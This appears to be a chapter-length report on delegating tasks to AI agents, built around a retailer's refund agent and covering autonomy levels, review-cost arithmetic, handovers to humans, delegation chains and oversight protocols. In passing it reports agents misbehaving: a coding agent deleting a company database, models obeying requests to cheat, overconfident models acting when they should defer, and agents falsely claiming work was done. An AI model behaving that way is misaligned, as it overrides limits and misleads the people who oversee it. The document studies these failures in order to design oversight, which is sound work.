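Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. It is easy to check whether a parcel came back within 30 days, but harder to tell from a photograph whether a jacket arrived torn. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until someone can check the result of each part, and delegating only then. The agent could confirm the order and the date, and leave a person to judge the photograph.

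Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on somebody's preferences. For example, no record can show whether a loyal customer whose claim is two days late deserves a refund anyway. Either a person decides each such claim or a manager decides in advance how generous the retailer will be.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its own IT requests in much this way. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works, because it gives no error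 rates and Dayos sells the product.

A simpler rule would be to refer every irreversible action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Agents like those would refer few actions under this rule, but the refund agent would have to refer most of its work, because most of its job is paying people.

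### Instructions that nobody questions

An office worker will book a room if her manager asks her to, but she will probably ask why if he wants her to shred contracts the day before an audit. Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that people carry out without asking such questions.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and system instructions set this zone for current AI agents, which comply with any request that doesn't trigger a clear prohibition. The ambiguous clause in the refund policy fell well inside the zone, so the agent chose one interpretation and paid 200 refunds. An employee might have checked with the manager after the first few.

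The paper recommends "cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should challenge a permitted but ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. The retailer can achieve some of this with a rule that the agent must cite a clause for every payment and refer the claim to a person if two clauses conflict. The rule works only for ambiguities that the agent notices. Another drawback is that people who receive too many questions begin to approve without reading, and so develop a zone of indifference of their own.

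### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Here they are applied to the retailer:

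| Level | Human's role | How a refund claim proceeds | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the claim and asks the agent to look up an order or draft a reply | Direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent checks the order while the employee judges the photographs | Edit the plan or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and handles the claim, and asks the employee for advice | Pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
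| 4 | Approver | The agent handles the claim and asks only when it is stuck or needs a signature | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles the claim alone | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

Since autonomy depends on configuration, the retailer could run the same model at any of the five levels and vary the level by claim. It might let the agent issue small refunds under observation, require approval for large ones, and limit the agent to looking up records when an employee suspects fraud.

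*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 products on this scale. Chat assistants mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents worked at level 1 or 2 while someone was designing them, but once deployed they often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A manager who built an agent step by step may therefore not realise how rarely it will ask for approval after deployment. People also seem to supervise hard tasks less closely than easy ones. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

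To find a suitable level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose starting with no human help and adding it until the agent reaches a target. Suppose the retailer wants 98% of its 500 old test claims decided correctly. If the agent manages 96% alone, the retailer repeats the test with a person approving or rejecting its decisions, and then with a person giving advice. The first arrangement to reach 98% is the most autonomy that the agent's accuracy justifies. The score counts a harmless error the same as a disastrous one, so the retailer may still need to choose a lower level if the task is critical.

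The names of the levels can mislead because another scale, in *Defining AI Agents*, uses "consultant" and "collaborator" to describe the AI. Its "AI consultant" acts only when a person asks, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the human and the agent leads the work. Feng and colleagues' "user" can also be another AI agent, so a program might give the approvals at level 4. An ownership record that provides for approval should therefore name the person who gives it.

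### When a review pays for itself

At level 4, somebody has to specify which claims need a signature. For claims with a price, arithmetic can help. Let p be the agent's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error, and r the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss on a claim is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − c) × L, but the retailer also pays r. The review is worth its cost when:

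p × c × L > r

Suppose the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review takes five minutes of staff time, which costs $4. A review then saves 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of the claim's value on average, so it breaks even at $4 ÷ 0.016 = $250. Reviewing a $350 claim saves an average of $5.60, more than the review costs, while reviewing a $40 claim saves only 64 cents. If 50 of the day's 1,000 claims exceed $250, reviewing only those costs $200, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would cost $4,000.

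*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a more general version of this rule for software that reads financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every item, because some errors do more harm than others and reviewers vary in which errors they catch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also takes into account the work still to be done. An agent with a lot of work left should ask sooner, because a person's help may make some of that work unnecessary.

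The retailer's $200 cap is slightly stricter than the formula. On a $220 claim, the retailer spends $4 to save $3.52 on average. This margin of safety is reasonable because the estimates are rough. If the true error rate is 1%, the break-even claim is $500, and if it is 4%, the break-even claim is $125.

A $250 threshold, like the spending limits, would have missed most of the bad weekend's refunds. The 2% error rate is an average over all claims, and the new instructions made one kind of claim much riskier than the rest. If the agent got half of the claims under the ambiguous clause wrong, the break-even threshold for those claims was only $10. The retailer should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of claim, and revise the estimates with each test that the ownership record requires.

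### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers miss some of the agent's errors and also introduce their own. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of the agent's correct decisions, and each of these errors costs as much as one of the agent's. The net saving drops from 1.6% of the claim's value to 0.62%, and the break-even claim rises to about $645. If the reviewer overturns 2% of correct decisions, review loses more money than it saves, even if the review itself is free. The catch rate can also vary with workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as referrals pile up, so lowering the threshold, which refers more cases, can make each review less reliable.

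The formula also applies to each claim separately, so a dishonest customer who learns about the limit can split a $900 claim into five claims of $180. The retailer could prevent this by applying the limit to each customer's total for the month.

Some harms have little to do with the price of the goods. If the agent accuses an honest customer of theft over a $20 order, or tells her husband what she bought, a dollar threshold will miss it. The retailer could make up a dollar value for such harms, but it would be simpler and more honest to send all accusations and disclosures to a person, whatever the order is worth.

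The formula can also be unfair to particular claimants. Only people with large claims get a human decision, even though a wrongly refused $30 may matter more to a student than $300 does to a law firm. If the agent gets 10% of claims involving Portuguese-speaking sellers wrong, the break-even for those claims falls from $250 to $50. Even if the retailer measures that error rate, the formula justifies the extra reviews only because they save money, not because the sellers deserve equal treatment. Checking a random sample of small claims and letting any claimant ask for a person would both help.

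### Why the agent shouldn't set the threshold

Telling an agent to ask when it is unsure works only if the agent can judge its own chances of being wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this with eight language models and records of real human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or leave the decision to a human. In most tests, the researchers also told the model how accurate such predictions usually were, so they could estimate the accuracy at which the model was as likely to act as to defer.

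That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. For a $50 refund, the formula recommends a review whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so an agent that behaved like GPT-5-mini would often act when it should ask a person.

Developers have since released much stronger models, which may estimate their own accuracy better. The experiments also show that part of the problem is easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, the share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained another model to calculate the expected loss explicitly, and it then chose correctly almost every time. But when they withheld the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% because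 it used a made-up figure instead. A model can do the arithmetic, but it needs a reliable value for p.

The retailer can get that value from its tests and make the payment system hold every claim above the limit. IMDA likewise prefers system controls to written instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". It is still useful for the agent to refer additional claims when it is unsure, as long as it can't skip a required referral because it is confident.

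### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose the refund agent asks a logistics company's agent whether a parcel came back, and that agent asks a warehouse contractor's agent to check. The contractor's agent confuses two parcels, and the retailer pays a $180 refund it doesn't owe.

Responsibility weakens along such a chain partly because authority and knowledge are split between agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the agent that hands out work has nominal authority but sees little of how the others do it, while the agent that does the work controls it without knowing the wider purpose. Each agent may also shorten the task description before passing it on. The contractor's agent may know only that it has to match a barcode, and not that a payment depends on the match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the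 last agent can act on a valid credential that no longer shows which user wanted the action. Records can have a similar gap, as in an example in *Auditable Agents* (2026) where a log shows which agent requested some sensitive data but not which agent had started the task.

Permissions can spread in the opposite direction. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists for Credo AI, a company in that field. One, who works in healthcare, worried that a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent that runs with that access, then let people without clearance use it. Tomašev and colleagues would limit this by having each agent pass on only the part of its permission that the next one needs. The refund agent would let the logistics agent read one tracking record, but not the customer's bank details.

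*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) tries to keep responsibility traceable by giving each agent a share of it. If the refund agent keeps 20% of the decision and the logistics agent passes on 90% of the rest, their shares are 20% and 8%, and the next agent has 72%. These shares may help an investigator see which agents made the decision. But using them to determine who must answer for it rewards passing work along, because an agent that passes on everything has a share of zero.

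Tomašev and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that each party answers for the whole task it accepted and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The retailer would claim its $180 from the logistics company, which could then claim from the contractor. *RAILS* (2026) would also hold a delegating agent responsible for its choices, including which agent it picked and on what terms. Both proposals need a person or company to answer for each agent.

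In a long chain, the person who started the task can't check every link. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the person for fresh authority.

Accepting liability means something only if an identifiable company has agreed to it in a contract and can afford to pay. The company must also check the work it buys, or it is just relying on nothing going wrong. Halting to ask a person works only if the agent stops before it does anything irreversible and someone is available to reply. That person must know what the next agent will do and with which permissions, or their new authorization is worth little. Both approaches require a record of who delegated what to whom.

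Nobody needs to interrupt Lindqvist over one parcel if the logistics company has accepted liability for its answers. But its agent should stop and ask before sending customers' addresses to a contractor who has signed nothing. The paper proposes firebreaks without testing them, and putting one at every link would probably produce more questions than anyone could answer. They seem most useful where work leaves a company or becomes hard to undo. Even a good firebreak only changes who pays, and Lindqvist would still have to explain to the audit committee why the retailer relied on that supplier.

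Agents within one company can also work against each other. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks the larger refunds. Such a conflict should go to a person who owns both outcomes, as Lindqvist does, rather than be settled by whichever agent acts last.

### Vague goals as a moral risk

An agent can misunderstand an honest instruction, but people can also give vague instructions because they prefer not to spell out what they want.

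*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. In the first study, 597 people in the United States each saw the same ten rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for each point reported, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it is a 1, report a 1", some chose a set of examples for the program to learn from, and some set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

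Of the people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples, and only 15% of those who set a goal on the dial. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to those in the first study. The researchers attribute the difference between methods to the fact that people who write rules have to tell the program to lie, while people who turn a dial towards profit can let it lie without telling it to.

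The 15% may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and moving even one notch from it counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. A more serious doubt is whether people who cheat for 25 cents in an online game would do the same at work. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The paper also mentions an older experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least away, so the temptation to use an agent selfishly isn't limited to machines.

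Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans, but the machines obeyed far more often. Across the die game and a similar one about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more. In the die game, general reminders about fairness had little effect on most of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

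Suppose a manager at the retailer tells the refund agent to cut refund costs by 10%. The agent could easily do this by refusing valid claims from customers who seem unlikely to complain. The manager didn't ask for that, but would have foreseen it with a minute's thought. If he can keep the savings and blame the agent for the refusals, he has a reason to keep his instructions vague. Whoever sets a goal should therefore answer for the ways an agent could foreseeably interpret it. Before the agent starts, a colleague could list ways of meeting the target that would defeat its purpose, and the manager could explicitly forbid each one or accept it in writing.

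One objection is that no one can list every reading of an instruction in advance, even though the reading that caused a failure looks obvious afterwards. PocketOS's founder could hardly have predicted that a coding agent would respond to a login problem by deleting the company's database. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) asks whether the user in such a case should have written clearer instructions or the developer should have built an agent that copes with unclear ones.

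The objection is a good reason not to blame people for surprises, but the owner must still explain them. It also seems fairer to ask whether the founder should have known what his agent could access than whether he should have predicted the deletion. What people can be expected to foresee also changes over time. Now that the incident is public, the next company that leaves a powerful access token where an agent can find it will have a weaker excuse.

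## Passing a case and its responsibility to a person

At 16:55 on a Tuesday, the refund agent refers a $900 claim to the reviewer on duty because it exceeds the $200 limit. The customer says a marketplace seller's sofa arrived with a broken frame. The reviewer goes home at 17:00. The policy manager doesn't want customers to wait overnight, so he has added a rule that the agent pays any referred claim of up to $1,000 if nobody replies within 35 minutes. Lindqvist accepted the rule in writing and extended the agent's signed permission to match. Nobody replies, and at 17:30 the agent pays. On Wednesday the seller shows that the customer's photograph came from an old advertisement.

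The agent was right to refer the claim, and the log shows that it went to a named person, but nobody looked at it. Sending a message only starts a handover, which is the whole process of passing control of a case, and the duty to deal with it, from the agent to a person or back.

### From trigger to return

A handover begins with a trigger, in this case the price. The agent has to include the reason for the referral with the claim, because a reviewer will look harder at the photograph if the agent found it suspicious than if the sofa was just expensive. If a trigger fails, the claim that the agent should have referred looks like any other payment in the records, so the retailer can find it only by checking a sample of payments.

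The notice has to reach someone on duty and tell them how long they have to reply and what will happen if they don't. The handover of the sofa claim failed at this step. Such failures show up as a long gap between when the agent sent a claim and when somebody opened it, so the retailer should record both times.

The summary of the case should cover what the customer wants, which policy clause applies, what the agent recommends and what it has already done. The last item is easy to leave out, but if the agent has told the customer to expect a refund, the reviewer needs to know that refusing it would break a promise. The summary should also link to the original order and photographs, because it can omit an awkward fact and still seem complete. People discover a bad summary when they read the originals and find that they would have decided differently.

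Acceptance means that a named person confirms they have the case. Without it, two reviewers may each assume the other is handling the sofa case, or both may handle it and send the customer different answers.

Authority over the claim must then pass from the agent to the reviewer. She has to be able to refuse the claim, ask for another photograph and pause the payment deadline. If she had opened the claim at 17:25 and was still reading at 17:30, the agent would have paid it before she could decide. A reviewer who keeps forwarding claims to someone else probably lacks some of this authority.

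The record of the decision needs to include who made it, when and why. The agent can act on "Approved" alone, but without a recorded reason, Lindqvist may be unable to explain to the audit committee a month later why the retailer paid.

Finally, the case returns to the agent, which pays the customer or writes to refuse the claim. The agent needs to know which cases the decision covers. A reviewer who approves a claim for one broken sofa because the delivery driver confirmed the damage hasn't approved claims for every broken sofa from that seller. The agent should also check whether anything has changed in the meantime, since the seller may already have sent a replacement. When the handover back to the agent fails, the same claim reappears in the queue, or the customer hears that the claim was approved but never gets the money.

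An agent can ask a person for help without handing over the case. It may ask a reviewer whether a crack looks like transport damage, then decide the claim itself. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (UK Department for Transport, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for driverless vehicles, in which remote assistants may identify an object or suggest a path, but the driving system keeps "final responsibility" for how the vehicle drives. "Responsibility" here can only mean control, since a car can't answer to anybody. The reviewer is responsible for her answer about the crack, but the log shouldn't list her as the person who approved the refund.

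### Who decides when nobody replies

The manager who wrote the rule and Lindqvist, who accepted it, had already decided to pay this claim, along with every other unanswered claim of up to $1,000. The reviewer made no decision on Tuesday. Companies often decide things by rule, which is fine in itself, but neither the manager nor Lindqvist had seen the photograph, so the log should read "paid because nobody replied". If the software records the time-out as an approval, the reviewer becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for a payment she never saw.

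A different default would have given the decision to someone else:

| Rule at 17:30 | What happens to the claim | Who decides it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The agent pays $900 | The people who set the rule, in advance | False claims succeed if they arrive late in the day |
| Refuse | The agent turns the customer down | The people who set the rule, in advance | Honest customers lose, and some won't complain |
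| Hold | The claim waits until morning | Whoever reviews it on Wednesday | Customers wait, perhaps indefinitely if nobody opens the claim |
| Pass on | The claim goes to Lindqvist's deputy | The deputy, if he replies | The retailer needs another default in case he doesn't |

The formula for deciding when a review is worth its cost can be extended to compare paying with holding. It needs one more quantity, D, which is what a night's delay costs a customer with a valid claim. Holding the claim is better than paying it when:

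p × c × L − r > (1 − p) × D

With the earlier figures (a 2% error rate, an 80% catch rate and a $4 review), the left side is $14.40 − $4 = $10.40. Holding the sofa claim is better if a night's wait costs an honest customer less than about $10.60, which seems likely for most people. If 10% of unanswered claims are wrong, that threshold rises to about $75. The error rate would probably rise under the pay rule, because dishonest customers would learn to send their claims at 16:55.

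Holding a case until someone responds isn't always safe. If an agent that guards a computer network detects a break-in at 3 a.m., waiting until morning gives the intruder six more hours. The default in that case should probably be a limited, reversible step, such as disconnecting one machine, while the agent keeps trying to wake someone. For refunds, the retailer could hold unanswered claims overnight and send any still unopened at 10:00 to the deputy.

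### The moment responsibility moves

Responsibility for a case should not pass to the reviewer as soon as the agent sends it. That rule would make the time of the handover easy to establish and give the reviewer a reason to watch her queue. But if the agent sent 300 claims at 16:59, she would be responsible for all of them before she had heard of any. The retailer could also meet its duty to check large claims just by generating messages.

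Acceptance is a better candidate for the point at which responsibility passes. It resembles a promise, which is Kiener's model for taking responsibility, because someone says "I have this" and other people can rely on it. Still, a reviewer may click "accept" only to silence an alert, or the software may automatically accept every claim on behalf of whoever is logged in. And if responsibility passes only on acceptance, a reviewer can avoid it by ignoring the queue, leaving it to colleagues who do the work.

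Perhaps responsibility moves when the person has the time, information and power to act. This fits the usual conditions for blame, which are control and knowledge. Interface takes this view of AI agents, suggesting that a prompt can shift responsibility back to users if they are able, and required, to intervene. But no timestamp shows when this happens. The retailer's reviewer had exactly the five minutes that an ordinary review takes. Whether she could have decided the claim in that time depends on when she saw the notice and what else she was doing. Her own account of this may be unreliable, because people under suspicion tend to remember being busy.

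Each of these views seems right about a different kind of responsibility. The reviewer has a duty to watch the queue from the start of her shift, even before the agent sends anything, so she can't escape it by refusing to accept claims. She takes on the duty to decide a particular claim when she accepts it. She deserves blame for how she handles it only if she had the time, information and power to do better. If she was on the phone to another customer until 17:00, she did nothing wrong. But if she saw the notice at 16:56, knew about the pay rule and left without telling anyone, she probably did something wrong, because she could have put the claim on hold in seconds.

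None of this makes Lindqvist less responsible. She answers for money paid on invalid claims, and must explain the $900 to the audit committee whether the agent, the reviewer or a timer released it. She must also explain why she accepted a rule that pays claims half an hour after the reviewers go home. The retailer still has to settle with the seller. A handover gives one more person a duty without removing anyone else's, just as parents who hire a babysitter are still responsible for choosing a suitable one and answering the phone.

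Some reviewers may take less care if the owner always has to answer for the outcome, but reviewers have their own duty and can face discipline for neglecting it. If the owner's duty ended when the agent sent a claim, the owner would have a reason to let it send as many as possible without checking whether anyone could read them.

### Taking over from a self-driving car

UK lawmakers have tried to settle in advance when a person has had a fair chance to take over. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* includes rules for cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey and require a person to drive the rest. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who could control it but isn't doing so. The Department for Transport says this person must be awake, licensed and sober but doesn't have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, which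 switches off if they need to take over.

The car issues a transition demand when the person in charge needs to take over driving, and this starts a transition period. Under the Act, the government must impose five requirements, as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, signal again when it ends, and respond safely if the person hasn't taken over.

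Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. This immunity ends with the transition period, even if the person hasn't touched the wheel, but it continues if the offence happens because the car didn't deal safely with the person's failure to respond. It can also cover someone who has just taken over. If the car hands back control two seconds before a collision that no careful driver could avoid, the driver doesn't commit an offence by colliding.

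The burden of proof is fairly light for someone who didn't respond. Normally, the accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. If they claim instead that the car didn't cope properly with their failure to respond, they need only present enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A refund reviewer accused of ignoring a claim would need similar help, because the retailer keeps the logs.

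The Act sets both a time limit and the conditions that make it fair, which avoids much of the argument about whether a particular person had a real chance to act. Tuesday's handover fails those conditions because five minutes before the end of a shift is hardly a fair period, and paying $900 to a stranger is not equivalent to pulling over.

Nobody can use the immunity yet, because nobody can be a user-in-charge until their car is authorised. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully implemented, including the regime for authorising vehicles, in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't set the length of the transition period. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop, and the Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should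 also set a figure. The government's draft safety principles, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), leave handovers to other parts of the framework. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the service operates under private hire rules that require a human driver, so it won't test the scheme.

Research on takeover times suggests that any fixed period for taking back control of a vehicle will be too short for some drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An earlier analysis it cites found study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Most people are quick but a few are very slow, so a period based on the average leaves the slow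 ones in danger. Very long periods cause problems too, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

A driver who has started to steer still needs time to avoid a collision. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the same researchers tested 57 people in simulated driving at 100 km/h. Nine times each, participants had seven seconds to avoid a collision. Safety and comfort were best when about five or six seconds remained after the driver had regained control. In denser traffic, the same seven seconds led to harder braking and more worry. Drivers in real cars may behave differently, since four manufacturers reported average takeover times of only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

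These figures don't transfer to refund reviewers, who have minutes or hours, though reviewers, like drivers, probably differ in speed and take longer on harder cases. Two other differences matter more. A driver can look through the windscreen, while a reviewer mostly sees what the agent sends her. A driver also has only one car to take over, but the agent can refer 20 claims to the same reviewer at once, so a period that is long enough for each claim may be far too short for all of them.

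### Handing over patients

Hospital doctors pass patients to each other at every change of shift. The doctor who takes over at night is in a position like the reviewer's. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that she is responsible for more patients than usual, doesn't know most of them, and has less supervision from senior doctors.

I-PASS is a structure for handoff conversations between doctors. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists its five elements: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, the tasks still to do, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a "synthesis by the receiver". In this last step, the doctor taking over accepts the case by restating it in her own words, which demands more of her than clicking a button and lets the departing doctor correct her.

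The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. After doctors in training began to use the handover program, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

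The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else in the same period may explain part of the improvement. Harm that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from having healthier patients. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the method in use, so a company that copies only the five headings may not get the same result.

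Later results are less encouraging. A 2021 trial in Argentina introduced I-PASS in six children's intensive care units at different times, so that researchers could compare units using it with units still waiting. Staff followed the structure much better, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about a quarter or a rise of about a third. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handovers stayed better for 18 months, without significant changes in readmissions and several other outcomes. Structure seems fairly likely to improve what people pass on, but the evidence that it prevents harm is weaker.

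A retailer can still use parts of I-PASS with little effort. The agent could state the urgency at the top of each referral, list what remains to be done, and include a contingency plan, such as refusing the claim if the customer sends no second photograph by Friday. For large claims, the reviewer could write one sentence about what she is deciding and why.

But a doctor who hands over a patient has usually examined them, can say "I have a bad feeling about this one", and may be questioned the next day if she left something out. The agent has no career at stake and may describe checks it never made. If the reviewer misunderstands the case, the agent may fail to correct her because it is working from the same mistaken summary. Hospital handovers also happen at fixed times, when both doctors expect them, while the agent can interrupt at any moment. The retailer could remove that difference for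 non-urgent claims by having the agent collect them and send them at 9:00 and 14:00.

### What the protocols leave open

Developers have begun to standardise how software requests input from people. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects AI applications to outside tools. It lets a server, the program that provides a tool, request information from the user during a task. The retailer's payment system could use this to request a decision on whether to release the $900. The reviewer's program would show her the request and, after she answered, repeat the original instruction. The documentation of the related Agent Client Protocol describes this sequence.

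Under the Model Context Protocol, a person can respond to a request by accepting, declining or cancelling. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that "cancel" means the person dismissed the request without making a choice. Separating dismissal from refusal is useful because a system with only "accept" and "decline" would have to count a closed window as one of them. But none of the three replies covers a reviewer who has gone home. If she doesn't answer, her program has nothing to send back, so the payment would presumably wait. A developer can still add a timer that sends a default reply for her, but the developer then chooses what that reply is.

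A draft of the Model Context Protocol requires the user's program to show which server is asking and to let people revise their answers to a form before sending them. Otherwise it "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". One company might show the photographs and the seller's history beside the question, while another might show only the amount and a button, but "accept" looks the same in both logs. It doesn't show whether the person had authority to approve $900 or had read the claim. It also doesn't mean that the person has taken over the case, because the software only asked a question and will continue once it has the answer.

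Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing tasks between agents. An agent can mark a task as needing input and wait, but another agent may supply that input, so a request for human judgement could be answered without reaching a human. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude that MCP and A2A make it easier for systems to work together but "do not establish trustworthy delegation". They also warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

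No message format can ensure that somebody is at their desk at 17:00, so this isn't really a fault in the protocols. The retailer has to decide who may accept a claim, how long they have to reply, what happens if they don't, and whether they are taking over the claim or only answering a question about it.

### Babysitting agents

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how delegation goes wrong for people who already use agents. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for delegation failures, in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted these failures into 23 kinds.

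Several of these are handover failures. In 4.2% of the reported failures, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on. In 4.5%, it handed the work back unfinished. The most common failure affecting handovers, at 10.3%, was an agent reporting that it had done something it hadn't. One user found that an agent had claimed to update 15 files but had missed one. A reviewer who relied on a summary like that would be deciding the case on false information.

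These percentages don't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post, most of the communities were about programming or running models, and the software missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. People are also more likely to complain online about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, so unnecessary questions may be more common than the figures suggest.

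The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, each describing one kind of failure. Participants generally expected the kinds they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. Acting without asking and falsely reporting work as done were among the serious, hard-to-notice failures, while participants considered unnecessary questions fairly harmless. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were giving opinions about scenarios, so the study doesn't show how many serious failures people miss in practice.

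If the ratings are roughly right, though, complaints are a poor guide to improving handovers. The retailer's reviewers will notice every pointless referral and ask for fewer of them. They never see the claims that the agent should have referred but didn't, so they won't complain about those. If the policy manager adjusts the agent based only on complaints, he will probably remove some useful referrals along with the pointless ones.

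Asking reviewers to remember failures wouldn't help much either. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure, although the scenarios later reminded people of many more. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system, such as screenshots, so they don't have to rely on the agent's report. For a refund, the payment system could supply the amounts and times, and the warehouse the delivery record. Lindqvist could also send an invented $900 claim through the system at 16:55 every few weeks, with payment disabled, and see who picks it up.

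## Giving the overseer real control

Suppose the $900 sofa claim had arrived at 14:00 instead of 16:55, and the reviewer had looked at the photograph from the old advertisement and approved the refund. Lindqvist could ask the reviewer what she saw. But it would be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible for the loss if the software had shown her a thumbnail and given her 40 seconds. It would be fairer if she had been given the full-size picture, a tool for finding earlier copies of it, and ten free minutes.

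It is fair to hold an overseer responsible for an outcome only if she had the time, information and power to do better, and was in a fit state to use them. Companies often assume that anyone with an "approve" button meets these conditions.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to do anything else. Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility.

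Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons or facts change. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In that theory, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

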